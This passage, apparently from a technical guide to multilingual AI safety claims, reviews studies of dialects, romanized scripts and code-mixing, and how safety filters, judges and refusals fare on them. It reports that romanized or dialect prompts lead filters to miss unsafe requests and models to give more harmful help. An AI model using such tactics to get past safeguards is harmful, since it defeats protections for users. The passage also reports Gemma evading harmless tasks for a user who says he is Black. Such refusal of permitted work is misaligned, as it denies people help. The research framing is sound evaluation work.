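Abdelnasser and colleagues graded the replies with another model, Qwen3Guard, and compared its grades with those of human experts on 1,440 replies from the three Arabic models. Qwen3Guard agreed with the experts 84.7% of the time and caught 89% of the unsafe replies. The experts also found that 98.5% of the replies were in standard Arabic, although most of the prompts were in dialect. Qwen3Guard therefore rarely graded dialect, so any trouble it has with dialect can explain little of the difference for those models.

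The result still depends on the judge. For Qwen 3.8, a second judge, Llama Guard 4, also found more unsafe replies in every dialect than in the standard. A third, PolyGuard, found no clear pattern, but it had flagged only 6.7% of the unsafe replies in the human check. A developer that used PolyGuard alone might have concluded that dialect made no difference.

Translation is harder to rule out as a cause of the measured difference. Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote the dialect prompts and corrected its own drafts. Native speakers checked 120 of the Egyptian prompts, and checks of the other four dialects were still under way. If the model made a request blunter or vaguer, some of the difference comes from the translation rather than the dialect. The model also had instructions to preserve safety-related terms, so it may have kept standard words where a speaker would use local ones, and the real differences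 could then be larger.

The best test would use the same requests written by speakers of each dialect. Zaghouani and colleagues sent seven models 500 prompts from a collection written by dialect speakers. Between 0.2% and 4.6% of each model's replies were unsafe, but the paper does not split the results by dialect. About a tenth of the collection is Moroccan. If the sample had the same share, it would include about 50 Moroccan prompts. All 23 unsafe replies from the worst model, GPT-4o-mini, could in theory have been to those prompts, which would make nearly half of its replies to Moroccan prompts unsafe. The judge also tended to miss unsafe replies, so the true rates are probably higher.

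### Judges and filters that misread dialects

A judge that misreads dialect can make a safe model look unsafe or an unsafe model look safe. Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024), in *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, tested three small models as judges of toxic language. They took English statements that people had already rated and produced versions in 60 varieties of ten languages or language groups. The judges scored 96% on average for consistency between a standard variety and its dialects, but agreed with the human ratings only 49% of the time.

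The 96% is limited reassurance because it compares how often a judge is right in the standard and in the dialect, without checking whether it is right about the same statements. A judge that was right about one half of the statements in standard Finnish and the other half in a Finnish dialect would score 100%. A judge can also be consistent but inaccurate. With the ratings sorted into three grades, Aya-23's ratings matched people's on 46% of statements in standard Finnish and 43–46% in the dialects. Another judge, NeMo, matched them on 54% in standard Finnish but only 37–44% in the dialects.

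Almost none of this text came from speakers. One program converted the English statements into dialects by rule, another generated the Finnish dialects, and machine translation produced most of the rest. The exception was a Bengali speaker from Dhaka, who rephrased the statements aloud for a speech-recognition program to transcribe. Conversion rules can put more dialect features into a sentence than anyone would use. NeMo did about as badly on converted Australian English as on converted African American English (59% on each, against 64% on the standard), and the low Australian score may be due more to the rules than to the dialect. The judges did fail on this text, but it isn't clear how often they would fail on real speech, and all three are old.

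Filters that screen messages before or after they reach a model can fail in the same way. Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Localization*, built RabakBench to test 13 of these filters on Singlish, Chinese, Malay and Tamil. The benchmark has 1,341 Singlish texts, some from local web forums and some written by models to fool filters. A model translated them into the other three languages. On the Singlish texts, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard had an F1 score of 0.82, and the Perspective API, a widely used commercial filter, had 0.38.

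Chua and colleagues contrast these scores with results on ordinary English tests. WildGuard, for instance, scored 0.86 in English and averaged 0.47 on RabakBench. But that average includes a score of 0.02 for Tamil. On Singlish, WildGuard scored 0.79, only a little lower than its English score, even though the texts were deliberately difficult. RabakBench has no standard English version of the same texts, so it can't show how much of the drop is due to Singlish.

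Models labelled the RabakBench texts by majority vote, after being checked against human experts on 50 texts, so some of the filters' apparent errors may be labelling errors. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) adds that the forum texts mostly reflect people talking to each other, not to a chatbot. RabakBench is good evidence that some filters handle Singlish badly, but it doesn't measure whether a chat model answers harmful requests in Singlish.

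### Worse treatment of harmless users

The Singlish expressions that filters misread include "jump down MRT track", which people in Singapore say when they are fed up. The MRT is the country's metro. Most of the filters flagged the expression as a serious sign of self-harm. This failure differs from answering a harmful request because the person has asked for nothing harmful and still gets worse service.

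The two failures need separate results. A model that refused everything in Singlish would refuse every harmful request but be useless to anyone who writes Singlish. A model could also refuse harmful requests equally well in every dialect and still treat speakers of some dialects worse. Hofmann and colleagues found that all the models they tested were more likely to assign speakers of African American English lower-prestige jobs, convict them of crimes and sentence them to death. Refusal tests would not have detected any of this. The tasks were constructed and the models are several generations old, so the result is a reason to test current models but does not predict how they will behave.

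Haq and Saldías ran a milder test on two newer models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3-VL. They asked the models to finish sentences taken from Wikipedia, such as one about criticisms of anarchism. Only the instruction changed. It was in standard English, African American English or Singlish, or it was in standard English and stated the user's race or nationality. Qwen never refused. Gemma evaded the task in about 2,200 attempts per version as follows:

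| Instruction | Evasive replies |
|---|---|
| Standard English | 95 |
| African American English | 116 |
| Singlish | 16 |
| Standard English, from a user who says he is Black | 630 |

Haq and Saldías call the effect a "dialect jailbreak" because writing in a dialect led to far fewer refusals than stating an identity. The name is misleading about whether dialects weaken a model's safeguards, because African American English led to slightly more evasion than plain standard English. The requests were also harmless, and nearly all the "refusals" were replies that, for example, asked for the full prompt. Only 38 replies in the study were outright refusals on policy grounds.

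The striking number for Singlish comes from a single instruction, which the researchers wrote with a model's help and checked against descriptions of the dialect. A differently worded instruction might have produced 16 evasions or 100. The result for African American English also comes from a single instruction, written and checked the same way. The main finding is that Gemma failed to do a harmless task more than a quarter of the time when the user said he was Black. This is a serious failure of the model, but it is a reaction to a stated identity, and a developer shouldn't report it as a result about dialect.

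Testing whether a model treats dialect writers worse requires pairs of harmless messages with the same meaning, one in the standard variety and one in the dialect. The tester can then compare how often the model helps, how good its answers are and what it infers about the writer. A set of harmful prompts can't measure these differences, however many dialects it includes.

### When to name a dialect separately

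No developer can test every dialect, and the evidence doesn't suggest that every dialect behaves differently. A dialect should have its own entry in a coverage claim if at least one of these is true:

- Tests have found a difference from the standard, in either direction, that is too large to put down to chance.
- A mistake in that dialect could have serious consequences.
- Many of the system's likely users write it.

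A measured difference is the clearest reason to name a dialect, but it can't be the only one, because a developer could then avoid naming any dialect by never testing one. The other two conditions don't depend on a test. The entry for an untested dialect can read "not tested", which is still much more useful to a buyer than "Arabic" alone.

For Qwen 3.8, the measured differences justify separate entries for all five Arabic dialects. For ALLaM 2, the average difference does not, and the developer could reasonably extend its overall result to the five dialects because they have been compared with standard Arabic. It could not do so for intellectual property, where unsafe replies rose from 22.9% in standard Arabic to 40.4% in Moroccan Arabic. Egyptian Arabic would deserve an entry for almost any Arabic service even without these results, because Egypt has over 100 million people.

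A dialect with few users can merit an entry if mistakes would have serious consequences. A crisis line in Singapore should know how its model handles Singlish, including both exaggerations such as "jump down MRT track" and sincere statements of wanting to die. Leaving Singlish untested would matter much less for a service that recommends films.

If a model handles a dialect badly, people may switch to the standard, as Chua and colleagues warn. The service's logs would then show few messages in the dialect, and the developer might conclude that nobody needs it. It is safer to count the people in the intended market who speak the dialect, and to ask some of them how they would write to a chatbot if they expected it to handle the dialect well.

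Dialects that meet none of the three conditions can share an entry, such as "other dialects of Arabic: not tested". Under a restrictive definition, the claim doesn't cover these dialects. A dialect can get its own entry later if someone tests it or the users change.

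## Scripts, romanization and transliteration

Two people can speak the same dialect and write it in different letters. The name of a language doesn't identify its script, and a script doesn't identify the language, since Hindi, Marathi and Nepali all use Devanagari. A coverage claim therefore has to state both. In a separate standard, ISO 15924, ISO (2022) gives each script a four-letter code and a three-digit number. Interscript's *Romanization of Hindi*, for example, lists Devanagari as Deva or 315 and the Latin alphabet as Latn or 215. Language tags use the four-letter codes:

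| Tag | Language and script | "I need water" |
|---|---|---|
| sr-Cyrl | Serbian, Cyrillic | Треба ми вода |
| sr-Latn | Serbian, Latin | Treba mi voda |
| pa-Guru | Punjabi, Gurmukhi | ਮੈਨੂੰ ਪਾਣੀ ਚਾਹੀਦਾ ਹੈ |
| pa-Arab | Punjabi, Arabic | مینوں پانی چاہیدا ہے |
| hi-Deva | Hindi, Devanagari | मुझे पानी चाहिए |
| hi-Latn | Hindi, Latin | mujhe pani chahiye |

Most people in Serbia read both the Cyrillic and Latin alphabets and may switch between them in a single day. Punjabi speakers mostly write in Gurmukhi in India and in a form of the Arabic script in Pakistan, and many in each group can't read the other's script. Hindi has one official script, Devanagari, but people type a great deal of it in Latin letters, especially on phones.

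Phillips and Davis allow only one script code per language tag, so a message that is half in Devanagari and half in Latin letters has no exact tag. ISO 15924 has single codes for a few common script combinations. The *2025 Report of the ISO 15924 Registration Authority* (Scherer and Kučera, 2025) lists a new code for traditional Chinese characters with Latin letters.

### Official, rule-based and informal spelling

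Text in Latin letters can follow an official romanization, which a government or international body has chosen, usually for maps, passports or library catalogues. *Romanization Systems*, from the United Nations Group of Experts on Geographical Names (UNGEGN), gives UN recommendations for 30 languages or scripts. An official system may go unused. The UN approved a system for Hindi in 1972, but UNGEGN's *Report on the Current Status of United Nations Romanization Systems* (2016) found no evidence that anyone uses it in India or on international maps. India uses an older system called Hunterian.

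Many official systems are also transliterations, which convert one script to another by rule, so software can apply them. Some transliterations are reversible. In an example from the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Transliteration Guidelines*, a reader who knows the rules can turn "Elláda" back into the Greek Ελλάδα, but not "Ellada", which has lost the accent. For Indian scripts, the consortium follows the ISO 15919 standard.

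Informal romanization is what people type when nobody has given them any rules. They spell by ear or by habit, leave out accents that their keyboards make awkward, and drop vowels to save time. The same Hindi sentence shows the difference:

| Form | "I need water" in Hindi |
|---|---|
| Devanagari | मुझे पानी चाहिए |
| UN system | mujhe pānī chāhie |
| Hunterian | mujhe pāni chāhie |
| ISO 15919 | mujhē pānī cāhiē |
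| Informal | mujhe pani chahiye |
| Informal | muje paani chaiye |
| Informal | mjhe pani chahie |

In Pakistan, this sentence would usually be written in Urdu as مجھے پانی چاہیے. A Pakistani typing in Latin letters would probably write "mujhe pani chahiye", just as an Indian would. People call this Roman Urdu, but nothing in the sentence distinguishes it from romanized Hindi, so "ur-Latn" and "hi-Latn" could both be correct tags for it.

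Arabic speakers typing in the Latin alphabet often use digits for sounds it lacks. An Egyptian man who wants water might type "ana 3ayez mayya" or "ana 3ayz maya". The 3 stands for the consonant ع, which looks a little like a reversed 3, and a 7 commonly stands for ح.

### Why regular spelling doesn't cover informal spelling

A fixed romanization system gives each word one spelling, or very few, but informal romanization has no such limit. If each word in a three-word sentence has three common spellings, there are 27 ways to write the sentence. *BCP 47 Extension T* (Davis, Phillips and colleagues, 2012) gives a pattern for the common English spellings of "Gaddafi" that produces 48 of them, and those spellings come from editors and officials, who type more carefully than people writing informally.

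Romanized spellings can also differ greatly from what a transliteration rule would produce. One user of an Indian maternal health service asked what to do and not do in the eighth month of pregnancy: "8 month kya kuch krna chaiye ky ni krna chaiye". The Hindi verb for "to do" is करना. Letter-by-letter conversion gives "karanā", because a Devanagari consonant carries an "a" unless the writer marks otherwise. Speakers say "karna", and this user typed "krna". The user also apparently spelled the word for "what" in two ways in the same message, "kya" and "ky".

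Informal romanized spelling also merges words that the original script distinguishes. In Devanagari, कम ("less") and काम ("work") differ by a vowel sign, and ISO 15919 romanizes them as "kama" and "kāma". Many people type "kam" for both. Good performance on ISO 15919 text therefore doesn't show that a model can work out which word a patient means by "kam".

For these reasons, a test on converted text supports a claim only about converted text. How much this matters depends on the language. Software can turn Serbian Cyrillic into almost exactly what a careful writer of Serbian Latin would produce, though many people leave the accents off in chats. For Hindi, software that follows ISO 15919 produces romanized text that hardly anyone would type.

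### How script can affect a model

A model learns a language from its training text, and people use different scripts for different purposes. Hindi textbooks and newspapers are mostly in Devanagari, while much of the Hindi in Latin letters comes from chats and comments. A model may therefore have seen a disease name mainly in Devanagari and an insult mainly in Latin letters. The Latin form is sometimes easier for a model to understand. *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning* (2026) reports that one model understood derogatory Bangla better in Latin letters than in Bangla script, and attributes this to the large amount of Latin-script text on the web.

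Before a model processes a message, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. In a model built mainly for English, that vocabulary has many Latin-letter pieces and few long Devanagari ones, so a Hindi word can break into several small pieces. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) cites a study in which romanizing text in Indian languages cut the number of tokens per word by a factor of two to four. The romanized text takes less computation to process, but the model doesn't necessarily understand it better. The tokenizer may split the spellings "chahiye", "chaiye" and "chahie" in three different ways, and the model has to learn from examples that they all mean the same thing.

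The same paper cites a study in which models predicted romanized Sinhala much less accurately than Sinhala script. Part of that difference may come from scoring each token separately. When a word is split into many tokens, the later ones are often easy to predict from the first few, which inflates the score for Sinhala script.

Models may also process native and romanized text differently. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) examined small open models and found that the two forms activated largely separate sets of internal units, even in languages where the models could translate romanized text almost as well as the native script. This is a plausible reason why training a model to refuse requests in Devanagari might not fully carry over to Latin letters, but the study measured language ability and didn't test refusals.

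Filters and judges can have the same weakness. In *BanglaShield*, Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues (2026) trained a small safety filter to sort Bangla prompts into four levels of risk. When they trained it only on Bangla script, its F1 score, averaged over the four levels, was 87.2 out of 100 on prompts in that script and 39.4 on the same prompts in Latin letters. When they trained it only on romanized prompts, it scored 80.2 on romanized text and 44.7 on Bangla script. A version trained on both, along with code-mixed text, scored 87.8 and 84.4.

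Automatic scores for a model's replies can be misleading too. In *The Invisible Gap* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 wrote replies in romanized Hindi, Telugu and Kannada, and software scored how close each reply's meaning was to a reference text. The scores fell between 0.733 and 0.837, which looks acceptable, but native speakers who read a sample disagreed. Only one speaker read each language, so the finding is tentative. Still, a developer that grades romanized replies only with software should have several speakers check some of them.

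### Medical triage in two scripts

The most useful evidence on real messages comes from *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025), which tested eight models on 3,153 WhatsApp messages that pregnant women, mothers and carers had sent to a maternal health charity in India. The messages were in English, Hindi, Telugu, Kannada, Marathi, Punjabi and Nepali. About four in five of the Hindi messages and nearly three in four of the Telugu ones were in Latin letters. The models had to label each message as an emergency, a non-emergency or too vague to judge.

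The stronger models' F1 scores were 1 to 8 points lower, out of 100, on romanized messages than on messages in native scripts. In Nepali, the gap was often above 15 points and reached 24 for one model. In a check of 200 messages, two annotators agreed on the labels for 87.1% of the romanized messages and 87.9% of those in native scripts, which suggests that the romanized messages were not much vaguer.

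Khullar and colleagues then had GPT-4o translate 453 English medical prompts into each of the six other languages, in both the native script and Latin letters. Romanization lowered scores by 5.4 points on average across five models. Because the medical content was the same in both scripts, this is better evidence about the effect of script itself, though it is weaker evidence about what people type, since GPT-4o rather than users wrote the romanized prompts.

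In a third experiment, GPT-4o converted the real romanized messages into their native scripts, and GPT-4o and Qwen3-80B labelled them again. GPT-4o's score rose from 75.9 to 80.1, and Qwen3-80B's from 70.5 to 78.0. Both new scores were about as high as the models' scores on messages that users had written in native script. The models had been mislabelling some romanized messages that they could label correctly in native script, although the conversion may also have corrected spelling and grammar.

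Lower scores didn't always mean more dangerous mistakes. The table gives averages for the four best models on the real messages:

| Correct label and model's label | Native script | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency, labelled emergency | 66.8% | 65.4% |
| Emergency, labelled non-emergency | 21.2% | 15.3% |
| Emergency, labelled too vague | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| Non-emergency, labelled non-emergency | 83.4% | 67.4% |
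| Non-emergency, labelled too vague | 12.8% | 25.2% |

The models recognised almost as many emergencies in Latin letters, and they were less likely to dismiss an emergency as routine. Most of the extra errors were clear messages labelled as vague. If the charity's staff promptly read every message with that label, these errors mainly take up staff time. If the system just asks the user for more details, a woman with heavy bleeding may get help too late. So the same results could support or undermine a safety claim, depending on what happens to the messages labelled as vague.

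Khullar and colleagues estimate that the gap could cause nearly two million extra errors at this one charity. That estimate is too speculative to rely on because it multiplies the gap by the 41 million people the charity's programmes have reached, as if each had sent a message for triage.

In a further test on the translated prompts, GPT-5.1 read a smaller model's reasoning and picked out the pairs in which that model had understood both versions. Even in these pairs, the romanized versions scored about four points lower. Among real messages, most errors in Hindi came after the model had understood the message, while most errors in Telugu came from failing to understand it. A developer therefore can't establish coverage of romanized Hindi by showing that the model can translate it.

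Converting every romanized message to the native script can make results worse. When GPT-4o had to convert each message and reason about it before choosing a label, the share of romanized emergencies it recognised fell from 64.3% to 51.7%. The share rose instead to 69.3% when only the messages that GPT-4o had first called vague got this extra step. A service that adds a conversion step is a different system from the model alone, so earlier results for either script may no longer apply.

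### Harmful requests in two scripts

Kabir and colleagues ran the closest equivalent test for refusals. They romanized 2,049 Bangla test prompts, most of them from existing safety datasets, and compared the two versions. Six language models, used first as filters, classified 47.0% of the unsafe prompts as safe in Bangla script and 63.4% in Latin letters. The "unsafe" labels came from broad categories in the original datasets, so some of these prompts may be fairly mild, and the 47.0% may overstate how often the models miss harmful ones. But each prompt had the same label in both scripts, so labelling mistakes can't easily explain the increase.

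The same six models then answered the prompts. The table shows how often they helped with the more harmful ones:

| Model | Bangla script | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.3% | 29.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 37.2% | 40.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 37.3% | 41.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 44.2% | 53.0% |
| Command A+ | 32.0% | 17.8% |
| TigerLLM | 39.8% | 21.9% |
| Average | 35.8% | 34.0% |

Four of the six models gave more harmful help when prompts were romanized. The average still fell very slightly, but only because Command A+ and TigerLLM gave much less. Those two probably didn't understand the romanized prompts. On offensive prompts that deserved a useful answer, Command A+ responded appropriately 71.0% of the time in Bangla script and 25.2% in Latin letters, and TigerLLM fell from 75.8% to 32.8%. Azime and colleagues found the same incidental non-assistance in African languages.

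Ready-made filters also differed in whether romanization made them miss more unsafe prompts. PolyGuard missed 32.7% of unsafe prompts in Bangla script and 60.4% in Latin letters, and IndicGuard's miss rate rose from 30.3% to 62.9%. Llama Guard 3's miss rate fell from 57.3% to 51.8%. These rates cover only unsafe prompts, so they don't show whether Llama Guard 3 became better at identifying unsafe text or just flagged more romanized text of every kind.

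The six models are older or smaller than the leading ones, so the exact rates won't apply to a current system. The romanization is a more lasting limitation, because a translation model produced it and nobody checked the output by hand. The same model also romanized the training data for Kabir and colleagues' filter. The filter's score of 84.4 is therefore good evidence that it handles that model's spelling, but it could still fail on a Bangla speaker's spelling, such as "kmn aso" ("how are you", with no vowels in the first word).

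Studies of deliberate attacks have also found that changing the written form can weaken a model's safeguards, though Kabir and colleagues cite a study in which romanized or mixed text made attacks less successful.

### What "hi-Latn" records

The tag "hi-Latn" means Hindi in Latin letters. It doesn't specify whether the spelling follows a system, whether a person or a program wrote the text, or whether the text began in Devanagari. Text with this tag may also contain English words. The Unicode Consortium's *Hindi [Latin] Delta* records that one of the tag's display names has changed from "Hindi (Latin)" to "Hinglish", which many people would take to mean a mixture of Hindi and English.

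A developer that tested only Devanagari should write "hi-Deva", since so many people type Hindi in Latin letters.

A fixed system can have its own label. Lyon (2009), in *Language Subtag Registration Form*, requested the variant "alalc97" for the romanization that the Library of Congress recommends, so "ru-Latn-alalc97" means Russian in that spelling. For text that somebody has converted or translated, Davis and colleagues define the T extension. After the normal tag comes a "t", then the source language or script, then optional fields with more detail:

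| Tag | Meaning |
|---|---|
| hi-Latn-t-hi-deva | Hindi in Latin letters, from Devanagari |
| hi-Latn-t-hi-deva-m0-ungegn | The same, using the UN system |
| hi-Latn-t-en-t0-und | Hindi in Latin letters, machine-translated from English by unspecified software |

The field "m0" identifies the conversion rules. The Unicode Consortium's *New BCP47 Extension T Fields* introduced the field "t0" in 2012 to mark machine translation. A tag with "t0" would suit the romanized Hindi prompts that GPT-4o translated for Khullar and colleagues, because readers would then know that no Hindi speaker had typed them.

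In these tags, the result comes before the source, and the order is easy to reverse. Davis and colleagues seem to have reversed it in an example about Hebrew, according to a correction a reader submitted to the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* in 2022.

The T extension describes converted text much better than informal text. Someone who types "mujhe pani chahiye" straight into a phone hasn't converted anything, so there is no source to put after the "t". The tag is just "hi-Latn", which is also the tag an author would use for converted text if they forgot to mention the conversion. The extension also does not distinguish conversion by hand from conversion by software, because Davis and colleagues allow the same tag for both.

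Many people type Latin letters on their phones and let the keyboard convert them to Devanagari. The T extension has fields for keyboards and input methods, but a safety test rarely needs them. If the model receives मुझे पानी चाहिए, the message is in Devanagari, whichever keys the user pressed.

### Describing the spelling in a claim

Since no public tag means "informal spelling", the author has to add a description in words. It should state whether the spelling follows a named system, who or what produced the text, and whether anyone corrected it. Here are two possible descriptions of romanized Hindi:

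- **hi-Latn, informal spelling:** 600 requests that 40 Hindi speakers typed on their own phones in 2026, with no spelling corrections.
- **hi-Latn-t-hi-deva, regular spelling:** 600 requests that software converted from Devanagari under ISO 15919, with no check by Hindi speakers.

A buyer whose customers send chat messages should give much more weight to the first. The number of writers also matters. If one employee typed all 600 requests, the test might contain "chahiye" hundreds of times and "chaiye" never.

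The author should also name the script of the replies, because some people who speak Hindi can't read Devanagari comfortably, including many Urdu speakers and many people who grew up abroad.

### Unusual characters and encodings

Some odd-looking text is ordinary writing. Someone who types "3ayez" is using the digit as a letter, so a program that strips digits before a safety check would damage the word. Someone who types Urdu on an Arabic keyboard may enter the Arabic letter ي where an Urdu keyboard would produce ی. The two look the same in the middle of a word, but software treats them as different characters.

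A good test of whether text belongs with script and spelling in the coverage claim is whether ordinary writers of the language produce it while trying to be understood. Text that somebody has disguised, encoded as symbols or filled with look-alike letters from another alphabet belongs in a separate robustness claim, as does text garbled by faulty software. These things can happen in any language, and coping with them doesn't show that a model can read Roman Urdu. *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning* likewise reports its results for romanization separately from those for unusual spacing.

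People who replace letters with symbols to get past a social network's filters fall somewhere in between. Many want their friends to understand the text without the software catching it, and the habit can spread until it becomes a group's normal way of writing. A developer whose users do this regularly should include it in both claims.

Unicode, the system that assigns a number to every character, allows certain letters to be stored either as one character or as a letter plus a mark, a difference that even the writer cannot see. Kabir and colleagues converted all their Bangla text to one standard form before testing, so their results for Bangla script apply most directly to services that do the same. A developer that standardizes its test prompts this way should say so and apply the same step to users' messages.

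## Mixed-language input

Many bilingual people use both languages in one message, so a developer that has tested English and Hindi separately may not have tested the mixed messages its users in Delhi type. Some linguists distinguish code-mixing from code-switching, but *Code Mixologist* (2026), a guide to building models for mixed text, treats them as one practice. A mixture can also have more than two languages. *LionGuard 2* (2025) reports that everyday conversation in Singapore blends English, Chinese, Malay and Tamil.

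People switch languages at four levels:

| Where the language changes | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Between turns | A user asks about a fever in Hindi and sends the next question in English | |
| Between sentences | "Mujhe bukhaar hai. What should I take?" | I have a fever. What should I take? |
| Within a sentence | "Mujhe kal ki appointment cancel karni hai" | I need to cancel tomorrow's appointment |
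| Within a word | "entha problem-um illa" | There is no problem |

The last example is Tamil with an English noun, and "-um" is a Tamil ending. The example comes from *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan, 2026), a test of hate-speech filters.

The level matters because different parts of a system process different amounts of text. A filter that checks one message at a time cannot detect a switch between turns, even though the model processes the whole conversation. Software that detects the language of each sentence can handle "Mujhe bukhaar hai. What should I take?", but no single label is correct for the appointment example. For this reason, Das and Gambäck (2014), in *Identifying Languages at the Word Level in Code-Mixed Indian Social Media Text*, argued that programs processing social media text have to identify languages word by word.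 Even this method fails on "problem-um", which mixes two languages within one word.

### Borrowed words

A Hindi sentence that contains an English word isn't necessarily mixed, because Hindi has absorbed many English words, just as English absorbed "restaurant" from French.

Whether a Hindi sentence containing an English noun counts as mixed depends on the noun. "Mujhe doctor chahiye" ("I need a doctor") is just Hindi, because people who know no English use "doctor", dictionaries list it as डॉक्टर, and it takes Hindi endings, as in "doctoron se" ("from doctors"). "Mujhe second opinion chahiye" is mixed, because "second opinion" meets none of these criteria for most speakers. "Prescription" is somewhere in between, since many people in cities use it in otherwise plain Hindi, while others say "parcha".

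The tests can also give conflicting results. *I chuckled. Rolig pun där*, a study of English in two Swedish web forums, reports 1,093 switches, of which 1,059 were single words, the kind that is hardest to tell from borrowing. The English verbs took Swedish endings 61.3% of the time, but the nouns only 22.7%, so whether a word takes a Swedish ending depends partly on its part of speech, not just on how well established it is. Spelling isn't conclusive either. In *Spanglish*, a mailing-list discussion about language tags, Karlsson (2017) pointed out that Unicode's Nepali data contain the English word "horsepower" in Devanagari, while its Hindi data have a translation.

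A developer can't settle for every English word used in Hindi whether it counts as Hindi, but it can publish a rule, for instance that a word counts if a named Hindi dictionary lists it. Ordinary Hindi is full of borrowed words, so the developer shouldn't remove them from its Hindi test prompts.

### The main language

The linguist Carol Myers-Scotton published a theory in 1993 that one language in a mixed sentence supplies the grammar and the other supplies words that fit into it. She called the first, or main, language the matrix language. Hindi is the main language in "Mujhe kal ki appointment cancel karni hai" because it provides the word order and all the small grammatical words. English is the main language in "Can you cancel my kal wali appointment?", which asks for much the same thing.

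The main language doesn't have to supply the most words. "Doctor ne blood pressure medicine change kar di" ("The doctor changed the blood pressure medicine") has five English words and three Hindi ones, but its grammar is Hindi.

Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?*, found that scores on mixed-language text depend on which language supplies the grammar. They tested 11 models on factual questions in English and in mixtures of English with 12 other languages. On a scale of 0 to 100, gpt-oss-120b scored 28.3 in English alone, 24.1 on mixtures with English grammar and 21.1 on mixtures with the other language's grammar. For GPT-4.1, the three scores were 40.1, 37.3 and 36.9. But native speakers rated the mixtures as more natural when the grammar was not English. A developer that tests only mixtures with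 English grammar could therefore get misleadingly high scores on sentences that its users would find less natural.

### The Code-Mixing Index

Das and Gambäck also introduced a measure of how much a text mixes its languages, the Code-Mixing Index:

Code-Mixing Index = 100 × (1 − words in the largest language ÷ (all words − language-neutral words))

*MUTANT* (2023), which describes a collection of mixed Hindi and English texts, treats names, abbreviations and hashtags as language-neutral words. A text with only neutral words scores 0 for language mixing, as does a text in one language.

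Suppose a message has 6 Hindi words, 4 English words and 2 names. Leaving out the names gives 10 words, and the largest language has 6 of them, so the index is 100 × (1 − 6 ÷ 10) = 40. This is a high score for a mixture of two languages. The scale nominally runs to 100, but such a mixture can't score above 50, because the larger language always has at least half of the words.

The index ignores the order of the words. These two messages both have 6 Hindi words, 4 English words and 2 names:

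- **Fever message:** "Priya, mujhe kal raat se bukhaar hai, should I call Anita today?" (Priya, I've had a fever since last night, should I call Anita today?)
- **Report message:** "Priya, meri report ka result aur doctor ka number Anita ko do." (Priya, give Anita the result of my report and the doctor's number.)

Both messages score 40, but the fever message switches language once, after "hai", while the report message switches eight times because each of its English words has Hindi on both sides. Someone who had tested only messages like the first could report an index of 40 without any evidence about messages like the second.

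A claim therefore also needs a measure of switching. *Challenges and Limitations with the Metrics Measuring the Complexity of Code-Mixed Text* (2021) describes one, the I-index, which is the share of word boundaries where the language changes. Without the names, each message has nine boundaries, so the fever message scores 1 ÷ 9, or 0.11, and the report message scores 8 ÷ 9, or 0.89.

Researchers use different formulas for the Code-Mixing Index. Winata and colleagues' version adds the number of switches to the number of words outside the message's most-used language, then divides by the number of words. It gives 0.5 for the fever message and 1.2 for the report message, again excluding the names. An author who reports an index should print the formula next to it.

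All of these scores depend on labelling each word correctly. In the report message, "do" is Hindi for "give". Software that mistook it for the English word would raise the index from 40 to 50. If the author counts "report", "result", "doctor" and "number" as borrowings, which is reasonable, the index falls to 0 because every word is then Hindi.

Averages over a whole set of prompts lose more information. A set in which every prompt scores 20 has the same average as one in which half score 40 and half are plain Hindi, which scores 0. *A Dataset for Building Code-Mixed Goal Oriented Conversation Systems* (2018) explains that Gambäck and Das (2016) recognised this problem, and also that the average ignores switching between utterances. A conversation that alternates between Hindi and English messages has an average of 0. *Complexity Metric for Code-Mixed Social Media Text* (2017) describes a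 partial remedy in which Gambäck and Das gave one average for all sentences and another for only the mixed ones. They used it on Facebook messages, 28.5% of which had at least two languages.

No version of the index identifies the main language, because the calculation uses only a language label for each word. *From Human Judgements to Predictive Models* (2024) similarly criticizes such measures for not showing which language supplied the nouns and which the verbs.

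### Why two claims don't cover the mixture

Suppose a developer has good safety results in Hindi and in English, and wants to claim that its model is also safe in a mixture of the two. The argument would be:

1. The model refuses harmful requests written in Hindi.
2. The model refuses harmful requests written in English.
3. So the model refuses harmful requests written in a mixture of Hindi and English.

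The conclusion doesn't follow, because both premises are about requests in a single language, and a mixed request uses two. Suppose an office has one clerk who reads only Hindi and another who reads only English. Between them they can check any letter written in just one of those languages, but neither can reliably check a letter that mixes them. The inclusion rule from the vehicle standards supports the conclusion only if the developer's cited list of varieties puts the mixture under one of the two languages.

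To make the argument valid, the developer has to add a premise, such as "the model fails on mixed requests no more often than on requests in whichever of the two languages it handles worse". If the model fails on 2% of English requests and 5% of Hindi requests, this premise implies that it fails on at most 5% of requests that mix the two.

This premise is plausible because models learn from web text that includes a lot of mixed-language writing, and a model that responds to the meaning of a request should respond the same way however the request is worded. But the developer may have trained the model to refuse using mostly single-language examples. Mixed-language messages also tend to be casual and, for Hindi, written in Latin letters with informal spelling, so they differ from typical test prompts in several ways.

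The premise is about how a particular model behaves, so the developer has to test it. The developer doesn't need the premise for mixtures it has tested directly. The number of language pairs grows quickly as languages are added, so the premise is mainly useful for extending results to untested pairs, after the developer has checked that it holds for a varied sample.

### Evidence on the extra premise

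Checking the premise requires the same content in each language and in a mixture of the two. Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues had 3,017 texts, each in English, Tamil and a mixture. Language models had written the English originals. The filter, a small model trained on English, could allow a text, flag it or send it to a person for review.

| Result | English | Tamil | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless texts flagged | 6.9% | 6.0% | 10.4% |
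| Hateful texts allowed | 4.0% | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| All texts sent for review | 13.8% | 63.7% | 29.7% |

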